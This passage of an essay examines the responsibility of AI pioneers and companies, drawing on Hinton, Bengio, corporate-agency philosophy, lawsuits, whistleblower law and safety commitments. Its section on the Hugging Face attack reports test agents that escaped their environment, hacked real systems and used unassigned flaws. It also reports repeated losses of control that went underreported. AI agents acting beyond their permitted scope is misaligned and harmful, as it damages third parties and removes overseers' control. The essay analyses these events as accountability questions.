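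The biologists could arrange a moratorium more easily than AI researchers could today. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and the letter named the experiments to avoid. The moratorium lasted only months, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Genentech, the first large company built on the technique, was founded in 1976. No leading AI laboratory stopped after the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause. But AI in the 1980s was much more like biology in 1974. Neural-network research was a small academic field with little commercial pressure, so its members could have agreed to limits far more easily than today's companies can, but they saw no reason to.

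### What Turing, Wiener and Good had warned of

AI pioneers had some warning. In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He thought people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept such machines under control by turning off the power at the right moments. He said the danger would almost certainly come within the next thousand years if it came at all, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". In another radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he went further and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

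Turing also explained why the builders of such machines might not foresee what the machines would do. Someone can give a machine instructions without knowing what will follow from them, just as someone can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination.

By 1960 there was a working example. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described programs that learned to play draughts and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He thought they had already escaped their makers' complete control. He gave two reasons why more powerful learning machines would be dangerous:

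- **Speed.** A machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. A driver who gets the information too late has already hit the wall.
- **Literal obedience.** A machine pursues the purpose that people gave it, which may not be the purpose they had in mind. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, it may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine that learns war from war games may win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend.

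Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop must first check that they have given it the aim they actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". This is close to the problem researchers now call alignment.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once machines could improve themselves, the outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) predicted that the first such machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine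 the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition.

Two decades before the Nature paper on backpropagation, Good had identified both the danger and the broad type of technology that might cause it. So "no one could have known" is false if it means that no one had thought of the danger.

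Still, a young researcher who read all three men in the 1970s would have had little idea what to do. Turing thought the danger might take as long as a thousand years to arrive, while Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2001. Neither of them told anyone to stop. Turing thought that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they think, which was also Hinton's reason for studying neural networks. Good's paper opens by stating that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in a 1998 note Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

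The details were much harder to foresee than the general danger. When the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983, most AI researchers assumed that people would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Today's language models instead learn how words relate by predicting the next one. Wright (2026) writes in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* that this ability was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach, and that probably not even Hinton fully foresaw it then.

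### "Too sweet"

Hinton's position was different by 2015. Raffi Khatchadourian, a reporter for The New Yorker, saw him talking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom had recently published a book on how superintelligent AI might escape human control. Hinton said that he did not expect AI to match people before 2070, and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

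Hinton's words reminded Khatchadourian of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once they have succeeded. Hinton was probably alluding to this remark. The New York Times reported in 2023 that he used to paraphrase it when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, and that he no longer did so.

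Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control such an AI. Hinton answered that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He has made almost the same argument in his warnings since 2023.

This is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2025 that he had not been very aware of the risks. He may have meant the early decades, when he chose his field, and the statement is fair for those years. But he continued to work on neural networks at Google for almost eight years after he spoke to Bostrom. At the time of that conversation, he already expected governments to misuse AI and doubted that anyone could control it, though he was badly wrong about when advanced AI would arrive.

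Hinton made the remark at a drinks reception, with an awkward smile, and it wasn't a considered confession. But when he gave what he called the truth about why he carried on, he didn't say that somebody else would otherwise do the work. If that was one of "the usual arguments", he had set it aside himself.

It is unclear how far a mistake about when AI would arrive excuses someone. Hinton told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Many experts agreed, but his estimate was late even by the standards of 2015. In a poll that Bostrom had conducted, the median AI researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050, and Richard Sutton gave a 25 per cent chance of it by 2030. Stuart Russell was also warning colleagues not to trust such estimates. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in 1933 that anyone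 hoping to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Besides, many people born in 2015 will still be alive in 2070. When a danger is 55 years away, people have good reason not to panic, but they also have a chance to start work early. Parfit argued that nobody should ignore a small chance when the stakes are very high, and gave the example of engineers who design nuclear reactors. So Hinton had good reason in 2015 to spend some time on safety, or to support the few people working on it, even if he didn't have to give up his research.

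### Culpable ignorance

In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith examined when people are to blame for what they do in ignorance. In one of her cases, a doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He did not know of the danger because he had failed to read the latest issue of his medical journal, which described it. Smith distinguished the "benighting" act of leaving the journal unread, which kept him ignorant of the danger, from the unwitting wrongful act of giving the oxygen.

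The doctor is easy to blame for neglecting his reading, but it is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the blindness. Another doctor could be just as careless, leaving the same journal unread, and harm nobody because he happened to treat no premature babies that month.

To apply this to a scientist, one has to identify the benighting act. In the 1980s there was hardly a journal on the dangers of AI that Hinton could have failed to read. The warnings were scattered across radio talks and speculative papers, and his own networks could do very little. Wiener had asked scientists to use "the full strength of our imagination" to examine where their work might lead, but he admitted that this was difficult and that they could only partly succeed. Hinton did look ahead in one respect. According to The New York Times, he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was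 reluctant to take Pentagon money, when the Defense Department funded most American AI research. The move kept him out of military projects, but the military could still use the research he published.

In 2015 Hinton could already state the danger in a sentence, so he was not ignorant in Smith's sense. His failure was deciding that "we could worry about it later", as he put it in Stockholm. He also had an interest in that conclusion, because Google had paid $44 million for the company he founded with Sutskever and Krizhevsky. There is no evidence that money influenced him, and curiosity explains his choice well enough. But someone who badly wants to continue their work has a particular duty to check the belief that makes continuing seem harmless.

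Bengio's case is the clearest because he has described it frankly. He read Russell's book in draft and understood it, but he writes that he still thought AI research was on a good path and would need only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was "quite content" to keep trying to give neural networks the ability to reason, and glad that other people studied safety. His earlier work on attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, had already led to the design behind today's language models.

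Like Hinton, Bengio had the date wrong. But he also says he was looking the other way, which is a different failure, because someone who looks away prefers not to find out whether he is mistaken, while someone who makes an honest mistake would want to know. Bengio's ignorance after 2019 was therefore partly his own doing, and it excuses him less than Hinton's ignorance in the 1980s excuses Hinton. Still, his admission should not make him seem worse than colleagues who read the same warnings and have never described how they responded.

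### Agent-regret

Hinton divides regret into guilty regret, which he says he does not have, and regret about how things turned out. In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams described a feeling that fits neither category, which he called agent-regret. When a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, other people will rightly try to comfort him. But he will feel something that a bystander does not, because *he* was driving, and he may want to do something for the family. We would think less of him if he shrugged and said that it was very sad but not his fault.

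A bystander could share Hinton's regret that AI is coming faster than expected, or agree with his later remark that people might have been better off never developing it. His words in 2023 are closer to agent-regret, because he said that he *consoled* himself, which implies that he had a part in what he regretted.

Bengio expresses the feeling more openly. He writes that it is "painful to face the idea" that researchers like him may have contributed to something greatly destructive, and that he thinks about his young grandchild. His regret goes beyond the driver's because he also believes that he was at fault.

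The comparison is imperfect because the lorry driver has already killed someone, whereas the catastrophe that Hinton and Bengio fear may never happen. They can regret having helped to create the risk, but they can also work to reduce it, which is better than feeling bad.

Agent-regret explains why the replaceability argument sounds hollow even when it is true. Suppose the driver learned that another lorry, ten seconds behind, would have hit the child anyway. This might ease his mind a little, but it would be strange to say to the parents.

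### Why a duty remains

Ignorance of the risks greatly reduces blame for work in the 1980s, when the warnings were vague and the machines were weak. It reduces blame much less for Hinton after 2015, and least for Bengio after he had read Russell's book. If someone else would have done the same work, a person made less difference but is hardly less to blame, because otherwise every member of a group that did harm together could be excused. Whether someone else would do the work matters mainly to a person deciding what to do next.

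Neither excuse removes a duty to prevent harm from now on. Ignorance stops being an excuse once a person learns the facts, and Hinton and Bengio have both said publicly that they now know the danger. The company leaders who say that somebody will build powerful AI anyway can't plead ignorance at all, since they describe the same danger in their own essays.

Being replaceable does not release anyone from the duty either. Wiener expected others to develop whatever he suppressed, but he still thought he had a duty to tell the labour unions what automation might do to their members. He spoke to one or two senior officials at the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large American union federation. They listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further.

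Hinton is also much harder to replace now than he was in the 1980s. Somebody else might have found his methods a little later if he had never entered the field, but very few people could have given the warning he gave in 2023 and had governments and newspapers worldwide listen. His influence comes from the work he says others would have done, and he is responsible for how he uses that influence even if he was not to blame for the work.

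## Whether individuals or organisations answer for harm

A pioneer who accepts a duty in an interview risks little, because nobody checks whether they fulfil it. Courts and regulators can impose penalties, but they first have to choose whether to pursue the researchers who built a system, the managers who approved it or the company that owns it. They have usually chosen the company, though several recent lawsuits also name founders.

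### Can a company be to blame?

A company can be liable, since the law allows people to sue it. Whether it can be to blame is less clear, because it has no mind apart from those of the people who work there.

The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company can itself be morally responsible for what it does. A company has an organisation chart that shows who decides what, and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. French used the example of Gulf Oil executives voting to join a uranium cartel. Each might have private reasons for the vote, but if they follow the company's procedures and policies, Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for reasons of its own, such as profit.

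Christian List and Philip Pettit strengthened this argument in *Group Agency* (2011) by showing that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. For example, three managers might agree to cancel an AI test only if the models could attack outsiders *and* the test environment does not fully isolate them.

| | Could the models attack outsiders? | Is the environment leaky? | Cancel the test? |
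|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No manager has reasoned badly. But if the company follows the last vote, it runs a test that the first two votes imply it should cancel. If it instead requires the decision to follow from the first two votes, it cancels the test even though most of the managers oppose cancelling. Asking each manager whether to cancel is therefore not enough to work out what the company will do.

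List and Pettit think that people can fairly hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and controls which one it takes. Like Thompson, they worry that blaming only individuals leaves part of the harm unaccounted for. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company. The company's prosecution for manslaughter still collapsed, because English law at the time treated a company as guilty only if a sufficiently senior person in it was also guilty. Parliament created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter in 2007.

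The philosopher Manuel Velasquez rejected French's view in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983). He argued that a company acts only when people move their own bodies and carry out their own intentions, so blaming the company lets those people escape responsibility. Punishing the company also hurts shareholders and junior staff who may have had no part in the wrong.

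List and Pettit answer that blaming a company does not excuse the people in it. Its directors can still answer for how they designed its procedures, and its employees for what they did on its behalf. This is right in principle, but prosecutors have limited time and often lose interest in a case once the company has paid a large sum. After the financial crisis of 2008, American banks paid billions of dollars in settlements, but the journalist Jesse Eisinger counted only one top banker who went to jail. So Velasquez was wrong to conclude that companies are never to blame, but his worry that their leaders will escape blame is justified.

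### Who answered for the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face shows how these arguments apply to AI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models could turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the agents reached the public internet on 9 July, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

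Much of what is known about OpenAI's part comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. His allegations are one side's account, and no court has tested them. With that caution, the main parties were in these positions before the attack:

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who designed the test | Agents often used flaws other than the one assigned | The test, but not the servers OpenAI ran it on |
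| OpenAI's staff and managers | Allegedly, six weeks of signs that agents had escaped | Safeguards, monitoring and whether to continue |
| OpenAI as a company | Both models were highly capable under its own risk policy | Budgets, staffing, timing and disclosure |
| California's attorney general | The safety commitments OpenAI made in 2025 | The terms of OpenAI's restructuring, and the power to sue |
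| Hugging Face | Nothing about the test | Its own defences |

The researchers' knowledge bears on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Sixteen people from universities and AI companies, including OpenAI, had published a paper on the test on 11 May. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, succeeded 210 times in their experiments, but only 120 of these successes counted, because in the other 90 it got in through a different flaw from the one it was supposed to use. The post concludes that "it's not like nobody saw this coming".

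That claim is a little too strong, because finding another way into a practice target doesn't prove that an agent will break into a real company. But anyone running the test could see from the result that the agents would not stay on the assigned route, and so had good reason to check for ways out of the test environment. On Thompson's view, that warning may be enough for blame.

Bonta goes further in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, where he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes its usual protections when training and experimenting with models, despite having assured the public that it kept these sessions under strict control. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out and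 were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

If the organisation ignored the signs, particular people probably saw them and did nothing, and those people are to blame. If it missed them, perhaps nobody was watching, and the fault lies more with whoever designed the monitoring. List and Pettit had this second kind of failure in mind. One team may have known how the agents behaved and another how the servers were set up, without anybody connecting the two facts.

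California attorney general Rob Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But a regulator who relies on a company's own committee learns mostly what the company chooses to tell him. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. When the state subpoenaed evidence, OpenAI sent a 14-page letter and no documents, as YAC News reported.

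### What OpenAI accepted

On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) reports that the company called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident". The headline of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) points to the weakness in saying that the agents acted on their own. The statement is accurate, because nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, but using it to answer who was responsible repeats the excuse that Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat.

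OpenAI then accepted some forward-looking responsibility. It promised a broader review of what its models had done in training and testing, and later paused some of its work. Marcus (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* that by 25 September the company had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, complained that it had been slow to disclose all this and had described attacks as "interactions".

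In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta rejected talk of rogue machines and said that new technology does not put "the people behind it" above the law. Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that Bonta seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the leading laboratories had found.

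This reply has some force, because Anthropic and Meta have admitted similar breaches. It may be a reason for a fair regulator to investigate them too, but it does not excuse OpenAI, just as other drivers' speeding does not excuse a speeding driver. It is also hard to reconcile with calling the attack unprecedented. If every laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have prepared for it. If they identified it only afterwards, OpenAI has a better excuse for the first attack but a worse one for any that follow.

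### Consequences so far

Public officials began with demands for information, and many of them addressed Altman personally:

- In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general warned him to preserve evidence, according to Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. One of them, Brenna Bird of Iowa, said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company's network, in a statement from the Iowa Attorney General's Office.
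- Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced.
- Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence", as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026).

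In *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, Kapko (2026) reports that Senator Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence to support his inquiry. These general warnings helped him put specific questions to OpenAI, which counts somewhat against the complaint that talk of catastrophe leaves nobody accountable.

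California's lawsuit is the most serious step, but it names no individual. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls, and "Does 1-100", a placeholder that lets the state add people or organisations later. The state is suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws. It asks for a court order to stop the dangerous practices, repayment, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

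If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation. Still, the order to change its practices and the evidence that comes out in court are likely to matter more than the penalties.

Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, does not plan to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead asked the company for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A full record would help other companies defend themselves, so this request may do more good than a private settlement. But when an injured company does not sue, the courts do not get to decide who should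 have paid for the damage.

Criminal law is poorly suited to hacking by autonomous AI agents. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when someone knowingly or intentionally accesses a computer without permission. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could face liability under this law when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a similar gap in Britain's 1990 hacking law and raises the possibility of an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm.

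Such an offence would help because it would depend on the decision to run the agents rather than on the agents' intentions. Prosecutors would need to show that somebody, or the company as a whole, took an unreasonable risk, without having to find an employee who wanted the attack.

### Could the AI itself answer?

If the agents acted on their own, a lawmaker might want to make the AI itself legally responsible. The European Parliament raised this idea in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission did not take up the proposal.

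Pope Leo XIV also warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. In his view, people already know many of the ethical principles they need but lack the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

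His worry about responsibility is well founded. An AI system cannot go to prison, and it has no money except what somebody gives it. A company could give a risky agent a small fund, then tell anyone the agent harms to seek compensation from that fund. Companies already use subsidiaries with few assets in a similar way, so the precedent of corporate personhood also shows the danger.

The argument is weaker against giving AI systems rights. The law forbids cruelty to dogs but holds their owners liable for the damage the dogs do. If AI systems turned out to be able to suffer, lawmakers could protect them and still hold the developer to account for what the systems did.

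### Lawsuits that name founders

American courts generally hold a founder who serves as a company officer liable for the company's wrongdoing only if the founder personally took part in it, for instance by ordering or approving it. Anyone who sues a founder therefore has to show what that person knew and decided. Philosophers consider much the same things when they ask whether someone is to blame.

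Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher, was a defendant in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. He co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), the Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. He and Daniel De Freitas later left Google and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of the company's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google that October.

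She argued that the founders had known the product was risky and had left Google to release it. Her case against them did not depend on Shazeer's famous paper. Shazeer had said in an interview that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". The remark suggests he understood why a cautious company might hold the product back, but it does not show that he foresaw harm to a child.

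In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and she let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no authority over them, and she let Garcia gather evidence on that point. In January 2026 Character.AI, the founders and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a long trial, but no court decided whether Shazeer was personally at fault.

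Matthew and Maria Raine named Altman as a defendant in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which they filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam explicit instructions for killing himself (Washington Examiner, *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*). They also allege that Altman rushed the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. In October 2025 they amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about self-harm.

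In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT's replies had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. This argument relies on Ng's principle that responsibility lies with use. The principle is at its weakest here, because the user was a vulnerable child and a company that sells to the public can expect some of its customers to be vulnerable. Barmann reported that in November 2026 OpenAI still faced lawsuits over suicides.

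Florida has since made the same kind of claim on behalf of the public. It sued five OpenAI companies and Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* notes that the suit cites Adam Raine's death and a mass shooting at Florida State University, and that the state had opened a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI in April.

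The Florida Attorney General's Office wants Altman held personally liable for "his reckless and willful conduct as founder and CEO". A court will need more than his job title to find him liable. The allegation that he overruled his safety staff could succeed if the evidence supports it, because it describes his own decision. It would be harder to hold him personally liable for how engineers set up one test of hacking agents, unless he knew of the danger and let the test continue.

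These suits show how a pioneer's position changes when he starts a company. Nobody has sued Shazeer's co-authors over Sewell Setzer's death for writing the 2017 paper. The plaintiffs sued the people who decided to sell a product, which fits the ordinary idea of blame.

### Protection for employees who speak out

A court can judge what a manager knew only if somebody provides the evidence. Employees often have it, but they may lose their jobs or shares if they disclose it. American whistleblower laws give them limited help, because most protect only people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

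Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in June 2024 in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise. Several of them signed anonymously. They wrote that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable while governments do not oversee them effectively. They asked companies to commit themselves to four principles:

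1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish critics by taking away money they have earned.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

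The last request is the most controversial. A company can reasonably fear that an employee will misjudge the danger and reveal something useful to a rival or a criminal. But if the request is refused, a company that ignores a warning can also keep the warning secret.

California enacted part of this in September 2025 as one section of its act on frontier AI, and the rules took effect in January 2026. Developers may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

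The main gap in the special protection is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer like Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, might not qualify, even though such people may see a danger first. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high, since it must be possible for a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The protection does not cover disclosure to a newspaper, which was the signatories' last resort.

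Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect contractors as well as employees and cover reports of security weaknesses and serious dangers to the public, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026, according to Barmann.

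The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the act, and the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for them in November 2025. The directive covers contractors and former staff. It also protects someone who goes to the press, if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. These provisions come closer to what the 2024 letter asked for than California's law does, although protection still depends on a breach of the rules.

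Protection of this kind could have made a difference at OpenAI. If staff did notice that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, a report from them might have reached the attorney general before Hugging Face's alarm did. But such protection only helps if someone sees reporting the problem as their responsibility.

### Whom developers hold responsible

Research on AI developers suggests that many do not. The most detailed recent study is Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They interviewed 44 people, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, with 13 taking part both times. They found participants through the guest lists of AI events on LinkedIn. Half lived in the United States and 77 per cent were men. They included managers, data scientists, researchers and software engineers.

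Participants agreed that AI was already affecting society but struggled to say who was responsible for the problems. Their answers fell into several groups:

- **The data.** This was the most common answer. A salesman named Simon said that a computer is only as biased as the data people put into it.
- **Nobody in particular.** Simon had also said that people build "bits on bits on bits on bits", so that no one is fully accountable for the whole.
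- **The developers.** Some participants, including developers themselves, thought that only the people who understood a system could fix it. One of them, Manish, said that developers "can't blindly close our eyes" and blame bad data.
- **The users.** Edward called AI a collection of methods with no moral component. A government could use it to track dissidents, and a biologist could use it to count whales.

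When asked who should decide between competing aims, such as accuracy and fairness, participants consistently named other people and institutions. Even Marco, who held a senior AI policy position, described his role as telling others they would have to choose. He would reassure them that "we will not be holding either choice against you."

There were exceptions. Erik's company had the chance to automate a university's scholarship decisions for a government, but he blocked the project because he thought it was a bad idea, even though it would have brought in business.

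Anthis and colleagues do not report how many participants gave each answer, and one researcher coded all the interviews. People who attend networking events are also probably more engaged than most. The participants spoke before companies gave AI agents much freedom. Blaming the data makes some sense when a hiring program is biased, but it explains very little when an agent breaks into another company's servers.

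Earlier studies suggest that the habit is older than ChatGPT. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and found that teams often tried to fix unfairness through their data. Better data often helps, but people still choose the data. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), and found that companies often dealt with ethical problems only after outside pressure, and that much of the work depended on individuals who pushed for it without clear authority.

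Large surveys of AI researchers have asked more about danger than about who should answer for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, found that about 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. A researcher can agree with that and still, like Marco, expect somebody else to make the hard choices. An employer can make this less likely by writing into particular people's jobs that they must stop a test when something goes wrong. Thompson similarly advises naming the overseers in advance.

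## Whether AI companies have kept their leaders' safety commitments

An employee whose job is to stop dangerous tests can do it only if the company backs them when stopping is expensive. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made many public promises about safety, including some to stop. Most are self-governance, meaning rules that companies set and enforce themselves. Whether companies keep these promises also tests Amodei's argument for building AI carefully, because a company run by careful people should keep its word even when a rival is catching up.

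### How a voluntary commitment works

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. How firmly it binds a company depends on who makes it, how specific it is, who checks whether the company keeps it, and what happens if the company breaks it.

A chief executive's remark in an interview commits only the person who made it, but employees can quote a published policy to their managers. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "prioritise safety", because the promise includes no amount, date or threshold. Even a specific promise is hard for outsiders to check, since they cannot see, for example, how many chips a safety team gets.

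AI companies that break their safety promises usually face bad publicity, and sometimes a few resignations. Courts can occasionally penalize them too, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's assurances about how strictly it controlled its tests. The risk of being sued gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

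A company can also withdraw a promise openly, which is more honest than quietly breaking it. But a promise does little to restrain a company that can drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do. The commitments would last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

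*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers based the indicators on phrases from them. For example, the commitment on research into social risks became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company got a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

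The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of how they guard their model weights, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores could also be too generous, because a company that describes its practices well gets the same point as one that carries them out well. The 53 per cent figure therefore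 measures what companies have shown publicly, and they may have done more or less than that.

The study is more damaging to the White House, which set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report what they did for each commitment after a set period, such as six months. OpenAI published an account of its progress in October 2023, according to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, but this too was self-reported.

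In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. The companies chose their own thresholds, and neither government could penalise them.

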